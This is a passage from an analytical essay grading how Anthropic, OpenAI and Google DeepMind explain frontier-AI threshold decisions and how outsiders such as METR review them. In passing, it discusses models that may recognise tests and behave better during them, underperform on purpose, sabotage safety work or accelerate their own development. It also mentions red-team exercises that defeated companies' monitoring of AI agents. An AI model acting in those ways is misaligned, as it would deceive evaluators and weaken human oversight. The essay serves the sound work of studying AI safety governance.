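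That is a real reason, and Anthropic gave it publicly before making the decision that depended on it. An agency in the same position would satisfy most of the Fox test for changes of policy. But Anthropic didn't explain the timing, and a skeptical reader may wonder whether it would have reached the same view if the original standard had been easy to meet.

### How Anthropic's test for automated research changed

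Anthropic has a separate threshold for AI systems that can do AI research, because such systems could quickly produce other dangerous abilities. It added the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two in March 2025. The lower level was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher was a dramatic acceleration in the growth of AI capabilities. Every decision since then has been "not crossed", but Anthropic has changed both the threshold and the reasons it gives.

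In November 2025, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, mostly heavy users of its coding tool, about Claude Opus 4.5. None thought the model could completely automate the work of a junior researcher, although the median participant thought it had doubled their productivity. In the February 2026 survey on Claude Opus 4.6, none of the 16 participants thought better software around the model could make it able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Opus 4.6 scored too high on most of the automated tests for them to rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on the survey.

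Sixteen people are a thin basis for that. Even if they had been a random sample, a result of zero would be compatible with about 17 percent of all staff holding the opposite view, since 0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05. Some of the 16 had also answered differently at first. Anthropic followed up with them and concluded that they had misread the question or reconsidered. That may well be right, because the question is confusing. But Anthropic didn't follow up with participants who had misread it in the other direction, so the follow-up could only lower the count. Following up with everyone would have avoided this.

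Opinion may also be unreliable. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, but the tools had slowed them down by 19 percent. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial showed that skilled users can misjudge even the direction of the effect.

Anthropic admitted much of this on February 10, 2026, when it wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was increasingly difficult and required assessments "that are more subjective than we would like". Crossing the threshold would have required the company to write an argument that its models were not dangerously misaligned. Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on the survey. It therefore accepted one consequence of crossing the threshold without finding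 that the threshold had been crossed. That was a sensible way to handle doubt, and it came close to a finding that the threshold could not be ruled out, though Anthropic did not call it that.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The threshold changed from whether a model could replace a junior researcher to whether it could replace the company's entire research staff, or whether AI had dramatically accelerated progress, for example by compressing two years of it into one.

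The change in wording mattered almost at once. In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees about its next model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four more thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't hold one. The old wording would have required Anthropic to address those five answers, which hardly mattered under the new wording.

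Anthropic explained the rewrite mainly by saying that one company cannot make the world safe by pausing while its competitors carry on. That is a reason to change what happens when a model crosses a threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should rise from one junior employee to the whole research staff. A better defense of the change is that the old threshold was mainly meant to catch models that could sabotage the company from within, and the new policy has a separate threshold for that danger.

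### Four times the productivity, less than twice the progress

The Mythos Preview decision relied on a longer argument. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, an online summary of the system card, the model beat the best human performance on every automated research task, and Anthropic held its "not crossed" finding with less confidence than for any earlier model. Anthropic had measured a recent acceleration in its models' capabilities and had to explain why it did not attribute this to AI. *Section 2*, a companion summary, lists four reasons:

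- Anthropic could confidently trace the gains to advances by human researchers.
- The measurement looked backward, so it reflected the models that came before Mythos Preview.
- Staff reported being about four times as productive, but that does not make progress four times as fast.
- Early claims of large gains from AI did not hold up when Anthropic investigated them.

Reporting the failed claims is good practice, and an informed reader could check the tracing of gains to particular human advances if Anthropic published the details. The point about looking backward is weaker than it seems, because a measurement that doesn't yet include the effect of Mythos Preview can't show whether the model causes an acceleration.

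The productivity argument depends on how strongly research labor affects the pace of progress. Suppose that multiplying research labor by L multiplies the pace by Lᵃ, where a is below 1 because researchers also need computing power and get in each other's way. If a is 0.5, a fourfold gain in productivity doubles the pace, because 4⁰·⁵ = 2. If a is 0.3, the same gain raises the pace only about 1.5 times, and doubling it would take about a tenfold gain. Both values are plausible, and the first would put Anthropic at its threshold. A reader can't judge the argument without knowing what relationship Anthropic assumed and why.

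The "four times" figure is also hard to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers staff surveys one of the best available ways to track this risk, but objects that the public can't tell what Anthropic's figure means. An employee might be finishing the same work in a quarter of the time, or producing four times as much work, including many things nobody would otherwise have bothered to do. The first would speed up research much more than the second.

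### A doubling, carefully defined

Anthropic has since reworded the threshold twice. In April 2026, it clarified that the threshold meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities rather than the productivity of researchers. In its example, if the effective scale of training would ordinarily grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean 81-fold growth, which is two ordinary years of progress in one.

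The July version has more conditions. A model crosses the threshold if it could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster acceleration. Anthropic measures the doubling against both the rate it would have expected and the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

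The July text also settled whether AI would cross the threshold by only offsetting a slowdown, which the earlier wording had left open. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress this year and AI tools made up the entire loss, AI would be responsible for half of the year's progress, but the overall pace would be unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because there could be a strong argument that the trend would continue. It says the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems increasingly fast.

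This definition is coherent, and Anthropic published its reasons for it, so the definition does well on the question about departures. But uncertainty now counts less toward stricter treatment. In October 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Under the July text, Anthropic considers this threshold met "if we determine" that one of the conditions holds, so uncertainty mostly leaves the model's treatment unchanged. The exception is the question of what caused a doubling, where plausibility is enough.

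### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The August 2026 Risk Report raised doubts about this wording. Brinsa, a business writer, compared the report's public and private versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), using what METR disclosed after reading the private one. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

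An estimate of 1.97 is very weak evidence that the true figure is below 2. If its error followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, the chance that the true figure exceeded 2 would be about 44 percent. Anthropic believed the estimate leaned high, but even if the best guess were 1.8, the chance would be about 16 percent. This doubt appeared in the private wording but not in the public wording.

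Under State Farm, an agency's explanation fails if it contradicts the evidence the agency had. The public sentence doesn't quite do that, since Anthropic's best estimate was below 2. But it presents as settled what the company's own experts considered open, and under question four a writer should state the uncertainty. Anthropic has legitimate reasons to hide how fast its research is moving, but competitors would have learned very little from a sentence such as "we think the figure is below 2, but we could be wrong." In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risks were low but thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed.

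Other parts of the same report do better. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, as in a safety case, and lists ways the argument could fail. For example, models may have stronger covert abilities, or recognize tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. This answers the question about departures well, because the company stated the old conclusion, the new one, and what had happened in between.

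### The latest Claude models

Since June, Anthropic has applied the research threshold to a new model every few weeks in its system cards. In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 ranked the model below human engineers and found its progress on trend. In July, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 was comparable to Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting" for the company's researchers.

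| Date | Model | Threshold | Main reasons given for "not crossed" |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Fully automate entry-level research | 0 of 18 staff thought it could |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Same | 0 of 16 staff thought it could within three months |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Replace all research staff, or double the pace of progress | Gains traced to people; fourfold productivity is not double progress |
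| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Same, reworded | Not close to replacing researchers |
| September 1, 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Same | Well below researchers; acceleration in line with current trends |
| September 22, 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Same | No sustained doubling attributable to AI |

Two of these reasons don't quite match the threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 states in its summary that the model's ability to accelerate research was in line with current trends. But the threshold compares the present pace with the pace before AI contributed much. If AI has already made the trend steeper, a model can be on trend and still contribute to a doubling of the earlier pace.

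For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that internal measures "do not show a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". This wording is closer to the threshold, but it sets a stricter test than the policy, which counts a doubling that Anthropic merely expects and requires only that AI's responsibility be plausible. A company could therefore meet the threshold as written without showing a sustained doubling caused by AI. The body of each card gives more evidence than its summary, including internal measures of acceleration and lists of the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers. But most readers will look in the summary for the connection between the facts and the conclusion.

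On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, and again found the threshold uncrossed. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) accepts most of the card's conclusions but rejects this one, because METR had estimated a few days earlier that research inside Anthropic was moving about 1.9 times as fast as before, and possibly up to three times. Anthropic can reply that 1.9 is less than 2, but such a wide range fits a finding that a crossing cannot be ruled out better than a finding of "not crossed". Anthropic's wording for this threshold does not allow a cannot-rule-out finding.

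Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model falls short of its CB-2 threshold for novel biological weapons, and the results he quotes from the card support this. In one exercise, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding projects, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the virus project, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated how new its ideas were.

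Anthropic reports the evidence on both sides and explains which side it found more persuasive. It was also consistent in finding that Opus 5.5 fell short of CB-2 partly because the model shared weaknesses that had disqualified Mythos 5.1. Schauer thought a stated reason should carry over to the next case in this way. But as Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic doesn't indicate which higher score would have changed its conclusion. A feasibility score might rise from 3 to 4 to 5 over successive models, and Anthropic could describe each step as a modest improvement.

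The Mythos 5.1 card gives an example of a company discounting a score within a range it named. Anthropic tested a version of the model without safeguards on a simulated covert influence campaign, and the model scored within the range associated with the company's second tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and the targets were simulated rather than human. Both objections are fair, and Anthropic disclosed a score it could have left out, but both were true before the test began. Anthropic should have said in advance if a score in the range would prove nothing. Otherwise, it needed to explain why it didn't treat the tier as possibly reached.

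### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on February 5, 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could automate attacks from start to finish, so this was another precautionary finding.

Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The group said that once a model reached High in cybersecurity, the framework required safeguards against human misuse and also against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging safety work. It said OpenAI had released the model without the second kind.

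In the system card, OpenAI had called the framework's wording ambiguous and said that the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, relying on proxy tests and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. Critics, including a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to them.

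OpenAI does fairly well on the rule against after-the-fact reasons, because it published its interpretation with the model rather than in response to the accusation. It does less well on the first question, whether a writer explains how they read the threshold, because readers learned how OpenAI understood its framework from the same document in which the company relied on it to release the model.

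In Kisor v. Wilkie (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges should defer to an agency's reading of its own rule only if the rule is genuinely ambiguous and the reading is reasonable and reflects the agency's considered judgment, not a convenient position for litigation. An earlier memo showing that OpenAI had always understood the requirement this way, or an amendment to the framework before the release, would have strengthened its case considerably. Under SB 53, the amendment would have needed only a published justification.

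OpenAI also treated two similar doubts in opposite ways. It couldn't be sure whether the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed the model did. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy either, but there it assumed the model lacked the ability. The first assumption triggered misuse safeguards that OpenAI was ready to apply, while the second meant OpenAI didn't need safeguards that it had not put in place. There may be a good explanation, such as proxy scores so low that little doubt remained. An adequate rationale would have included those scores and the reason for applying caution to one ability and not the other.

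### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives much fuller reasons. The company reported conflicting results in both biology and cybersecurity and explained its changes to the tests, so a reader who disagrees can say exactly where.

OpenAI also handled its change of position on cybersecurity well. The precautionary finding in August let it act on its doubts while it gathered more evidence, without having to decide immediately whether the threshold had been crossed.

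OpenAI's biology finding is less clear, because the company described it in one place as crossing the threshold and in another as a precaution. OpenAI also said that laboratory studies might change its conclusion, which partly answers the last of the seven questions. It would answer the question fully if it also said how large an effect in such a study would change the conclusion.

OpenAI's "not High" finding on AI self-improvement is the finding that most needs a precise threshold. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is High if its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. This threshold is far lower than Anthropic's. An assistant for every researcher would roughly double the research workforce, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from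 Mythos Preview. If that figure can be taken at face value, a similar model at OpenAI could be High while Mythos Preview remained well short of Anthropic's threshold.

The comparison may show that the fourfold figure was inflated, or that OpenAI's researchers get less from their models than Anthropic's do. It may also show that OpenAI reads "equivalent to" strictly, and wants an assistant that can do everything a human engineer does, including the parts that models are bad at. The definition doesn't specify how strictly to read the phrase. Until OpenAI says how it measures equivalence, outsiders can't tell whether "not High" reflects the model's abilities or OpenAI's interpretation of the definition.

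### Google DeepMind's Gemini reports

Google DeepMind has sometimes given its reasons late. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, but published the first model card about three weeks later. Google explained that the early release was experimental. But the public could already use the model, and people who doubted its safety had no model card to examine in the weeks when it would have been most useful. The cement manufacturers in Portland Cement had a similar complaint.

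The company was quicker with Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025. Within days of the launch, it published a separate report on the tests required by its Frontier Safety Framework, and found that the model had reached none of the critical levels.

In cybersecurity, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set, enough to reach Google DeepMind's alert threshold. It solved none of 13 challenges from start to finish in a newer, harder set, and the company concluded that the model was below the critical level. Google DeepMind disclosed the result that counted against this conclusion and gave a reason for discounting it, so readers learned more than they would have from a score alone.

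Still, the second test supports only a limited conclusion. If the 13 challenges were a fair sample, a score of zero would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 21 percent, and a much lower rate may be enough for an attacker who can try many targets. The result also depends on how much time and computation the model had. If a company responds to a high score by building a harder test, it should explain why the harder test measures the danger better. Otherwise, it can keep building harder tests whenever a new model scores high.

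In biology, Google DeepMind wrote that the model's answers were accurate and occasionally useful but generally not new, complete or detailed enough to significantly help an attacker with low or moderate resources. "Generally" allows for exceptions, so a reader would want to know how often the answers were good enough to give that help, and how often would have been too often.

### The marks

"Partly" covers a wide range, from an answer with one gap to little more than a hint.

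| Question | Anthropic: Opus 4 | Anthropic: automated research, 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google DeepMind: Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and its vague words | Partly. Describes the user, but not how much help is "significant" | Yes. Defines a doubling and a cost limit | Partly. Leaves "many" hardened systems undefined | Partly. Leaves "significantly" open |
| Evidence held at the time | Yes. Scores for both models and a control group | Partly. Withheld its central estimate in August | Yes. Scores under two methods | Partly. Main results, with less on method |
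| Contrary evidence | Yes. Says it has not shown a crossing | Partly. Public version omits that a doubling was plausible | Partly. Reports mixed results, but two descriptions of the biology finding conflict | Partly. Discloses the cyber alert |
| Connection and uncertainty | Yes. Claims only what the tests support | Partly. Some reasons don't match the threshold | Partly. Relies on tests that may be saturated | Partly. Relies on failure at 13 challenges |
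| Alternatives | Partly. Explains why it acted before it was sure | Partly. Wrote sabotage reports without finding a crossing | Partly. Began with a precautionary finding on cyber | No |
| Departures | Yes. Explains the changed security standard | Yes. Explains the April and July wording | Yes. Explains the retired tests | Partly. Adds harder challenges |
| What would change it | Partly. Might lift the protections, but names no result | Partly. A doubling would, but it's unclear by which measure | Partly. Mentions laboratory studies | No |

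The companies usually quote the threshold, publish at least some scores and explain changes in their methods. They are much weaker on alternatives, since none of these documents seriously compares the chosen finding with the ones the company rejected, such as a delay for more tests. Where a company did pursue an alternative, as OpenAI did in August, readers have to infer the comparison from events. The companies do almost as badly on the last question, because they say that more evidence might change their minds but seldom say what evidence.

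The earliest decision in the table, a cannot-rule-out finding, does best on the tests. That may be partly because such a finding is easy to support. Anthropic only had to show that doubt remained, and it had little reason to play down the danger once it had accepted the safeguards. The "not crossed" findings need stronger support, but the reasons given for them are weaker, as one would expect from companies that gain by making them. Four sets of decisions are too few to prove this, and the later models were also harder to test, which may explain some of the difference.

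Anthropic explains its gaps by saying that nobody can yet specify the decisive tests in much detail, but it could still write down beforehand how it would interpret a high score. OpenAI attributed the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute to ambiguous wording, which it could have corrected because it wrote the framework.

Of the explanations a company can give for withholding information, confidentiality is the hardest for an outsider to assess. When METR studied the pace of research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the confidential details might help its competitors move faster (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)). The worry is reasonable, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would help others do the same. It applies to techniques and perhaps to exact figures,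 but hardly to how confident the company is, which alternatives it considered or what result would change its mind.

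## Who reviews the reasons, and with what power

In an external review, people outside the company examine its evidence and reasoning with more access than the public has. Readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing passages would change their minds, but a reviewer who has read those passages can advise them. How useful a review is depends on who the reviewer is, what they see, how strictly they judge, and what happens if they find fault. A company or legislature can decide each of these separately, and a good choice on one does not make up for a bad choice on another. For example, Anthropic included a review by Claude in the misalignment section of its August 2026 Risk Report. Claude was not an independent reviewer, however much evidence it saw, because the section assesses whether Anthropic's own models can be trusted.

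### Is the reasoning adequate, or is the conclusion right?

A court applying hard look review may uphold a decision its judges would not have made, because the legislature gave the decision to the agency and the agency usually knows more about the subject.

Neither reason applies well to a technical reviewer of an AI company. No legislature asked Anthropic to decide whether its own models are dangerous, and a specialist in model testing may understand the evidence as well as the company's staff. Such a reviewer can do what lawyers call de novo review, which means working out their own answer from the evidence and saying whether the company's conclusion is right.

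The choice of standard matters most when the evidence is close, as it was on the pace of progress at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, though from a different baseline. A reviewer applying a court's standard could accept either "crossed" or "not crossed", as long as Anthropic explained its conclusion well. A reviewer who had to decide which was right would probably find that nobody could rule out a crossing.

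Judging a company's conclusion is harder than finding gaps in its argument. A reviewer can find many gaps by reading the document alone, but needs the underlying data to judge the conclusion. The reviewer may also be wrong, since they rely on many of the same imperfect tests as the company. When the two disagree about a forecast, the public has two expert opinions and little basis for choosing between them.

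A reviewer should therefore report the two judgments separately instead of giving a single overall grade, because they call for different responses. If the argument has a gap but the conclusion is probably right, the company needs to do more analysis. If the argument is careful but the reviewer would have decided differently, more analysis may not help, and the company has to decide how cautious to be.

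### Anthropic's rules for external review

Anthropic asks for both judgments in its policy. A reviewer conducting a full external review has to address four subjects:

- whether the Risk Report contains enough information to assess the risks
- how strong its reasoning and analysis are
- whether the reviewer disagrees with any of its key claims, and why
- what Anthropic could do to reduce the risks further.

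The reviewer also assesses the redactions, without revealing what they conceal. The review covers their general nature and extent, whether the reviewer accepts Anthropic's public reasons for them, and whether they reasonably balance the company's interests against the public's. The reviewer must also state whether any redacted material bears on their disagreements with the report. This is probably the most useful part for outside readers, because it shows whether the public version was enough to understand the dispute.

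The reviewer's access is generous, at least as written. Anthropic may withhold material only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights, and it expects to spend some time answering the reviewer's questions. It sends the reviewer the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish anything, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review.

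The timing of external review is less good. The board and the trust receive only approved reports, so the reviewer starts after management has decided. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, and that it may later require this.

Anthropic also has conflict-of-interest rules, under which the reviewing organization, the people doing the review and anyone above them in the organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. None of these people can have a relative, romantic partner or housemate at the company. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs the trust's approval. It also says that a reviewer's revenue, reputation and success should not depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. This test is lenient, since an organization that earned 90 percent of its income from AI developers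 could pass it.

### When a review is mandatory

A full review is mandatory only if the Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed its threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report meets this description.

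Anthropic has not concluded that any model crossed the research threshold, so the duty has never applied, and every review so far has been voluntary on Anthropic's part.

The rule makes an outside check optional when Anthropic finds that a model has not crossed a threshold, which is the finding that most needs one. This is a serious flaw, because if the finding is wrong, Anthropic has no duty to let anyone discover the mistake. The redaction condition may already be easy to meet, judging by what the public version of the August report left out. Anthropic could fix the rule by requiring a review whenever it relies on redacted evidence for a "not crossed" finding.

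According to Anthropic, the trust has been able to request a review of all or part of a Risk Report since April 29, 2026, whether or not the two conditions hold. The review can be private. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* in August that the trust had not yet requested a review this way.

Williams and Freund criticized the narrow conditions when the policy came out in February. Anthropic's defense was that no well-established organizations did this kind of work. Williams and Freund replied that a commitment to hire such organizations would encourage people to create them. Anthropic now works with several outside evaluators, which weakens its defense.

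The policy also provides for a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, "not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could therefore object to a Risk Report being late but would have little reason to object to its being wrong.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic started with a trial report in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's models posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe by acting on misaligned goals. Anthropic published it with an internal review by two employees and an external one by METR, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see exactly what the public version left out. METR agreed with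 the company's assessment.

METR then reviewed two versions of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated February 11 and March 3, 2026. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly but could have added more analysis in places. METR broadly agreed that the risk was low. According to a machine-written summary on PulseAugur, its disagreements included concerns that the model might recognize tests and behave better during them, and that Anthropic might have missed some misaligned behavior. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March 3 version. Journal reviewers often have a similar effect, improving the text but leaving the main conclusion intact.

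The next review was more critical. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. METR (2026) again wrote two reviews, one of the original text and one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. Even in the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. This judgment was about the argument and doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high.

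METR recommends that people read the original review. This is sensible, because anyone who read only the review of the corrected text would not learn what the company had first considered good enough.

In November, METR reviewed the same part of the August Risk Report with much more evidence. It had the private version of the report and extensive internal data, which it also used to assess for itself how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could therefore judge the conclusion as well as the reasoning. It agreed with Anthropic that the models posed little catastrophic risk in mid-July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the research threshold, which METR treats as an early warning.

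| Anthropic's document | What METR saw | Time until METR's review |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, other material | Same day |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, February 2026 | Unredacted report, other material | About 30 days |
| February 2026 Risk Report, automated research | Report and other non-public material | About 10 weeks |
| August 2026 Risk Report, misalignment | Internal report only | About 10 weeks |
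| August 2026 Risk Report, automated research | Private report, extensive internal data | About 12 weeks |

These delays would be a problem if anyone relied on the reviews to decide whether to release a model. By the time METR reported on the models of mid-July, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Faster reviews are possible but usually shallower. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment on the day of release. It relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access.

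### Who controls the text

Anthropic has had different powers over different reviews. It could edit the summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation, although METR signed off on the final wording. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a company's power to veto a review makes the review less valuable even if the company doesn't use it, because readers can't know whether the company blocked other reviews, and a reviewer who expects a veto may write more gently.

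Those reviewers had started work under older terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members, who can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

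The terms of the November assessment let METR disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material, which mattered because Anthropic redacted a lot. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their content. It also reported that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Readers can't check METR's conclusion under these terms, but they know how much of it they have to take on trust.

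### Reviews at other companies

METR did comparable work for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI models used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies had the right to approve the publication, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR cautioned that it had not designed this pilot to provide robust accountability.

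In October 2025, METR published both its recommendations on the experiments OpenAI used to assess gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and OpenAI's follow-up. Reviewing methods is particularly useful before the results are final, when the company can still fix a badly designed test. Barrett and colleagues also did an outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

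Other outsiders have tested the facts behind a company's reasons. METR lists two three-week exercises in which people tried to defeat a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. A METR employee did this at Anthropic, and later another METR employee and one from Redwood Research did it at OpenAI. Both exposed new vulnerabilities. These testers could show where a claim such as "we would notice if the model misbehaved" was false, while a reviewer who only reads documents might have to accept it.

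### AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that describe how much confidence an audit can justify, which can help a reader tell a ten-day check from a deep investigation. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organization, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions.

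- AAL-1 is the best of current practice as of January 2026. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company's risks. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, either technically or organizationally. An auditor at AAL-4 could rule out the possibility that the company had deceived them about anything important.

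METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 would probably rank near the bottom of this scale, because most of the evidence came from Anthropic. METR's November assessment looks closer to AAL-2, although it covered only one kind of risk.

The scale measures confidence in the audit, so a high level does not mean the company is safe. An auditor at AAL-2 could conclude with some confidence that a company's threshold decision was wrong. Even at AAL-4, an auditor who had ruled out deception by the company would have to consider whether the model had underperformed on purpose.

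Brundage and colleagues also want audit reports to state their assumptions and the conditions under which their conclusions hold. They want a conclusion to lapse automatically when an important assumption fails, for example because the company has given the model new tools. The auditor as well as the company would then have to say what would change the conclusion, which is the seventh question for a written rationale. Several of the authors work for organizations that evaluate AI, including three from METR, and such organizations would gain work if companies adopted the proposal.

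### Auditors by the end of December

The US government has recently pushed more companies toward outside review. In September 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Anthropic says the accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the White House announced on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

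On this schedule, companies may hire auditors a month before anyone settles the standards. The phrase "internal controls" suggests auditors will look mostly at procedures, such as whether the right person approved a release. If so, an auditor might confirm that Google DeepMind's governance function signed a risk assessment without asking whether the assessment made sense. The commitments, as reported so far, don't require auditors to judge whether a threshold decision was right, or even well reasoned.

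The commitments are voluntary, but the companies could ask more of the auditors they hire. An auditor with access to the internal documents could answer the seven questions for each threshold determination made that year and report whether the public explanation matched the internal one. Comparing the two explanations would have revealed the difference between the two versions of Anthropic's August report.

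### Can a reviewer be independent if the company chooses it?

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is not meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. An accountant who had dated or lived with the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw.

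Payment by the company, the usual worry about auditors, is less of a problem with METR, which evaluated Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. METR also raised about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it is unlikely to need a fee from any one developer. But it does need access. An evaluator writes its reviews knowing that if Anthropic shut it out, its work would lose much of its value.

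METR's record partly answers Gyges. METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and in November it disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold that determines when the company must seek review. A captured reviewer would probably have avoided both findings. But they had little consequence for Anthropic beyond some criticism, so they are weak evidence of how METR or Anthropic would behave if a bad review could stop a release.

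Another reply is that few people understand these evaluations, and many of them have worked with or befriended each other. A rule that excluded everyone with a social tie would leave reviewers who were independent but easier to mislead. Anthropic's rule is a reasonable compromise on this point, although it doesn't cover close friends. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face stresses that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also ease the worry about independence, because a reviewer with no ties to the first could run them again.

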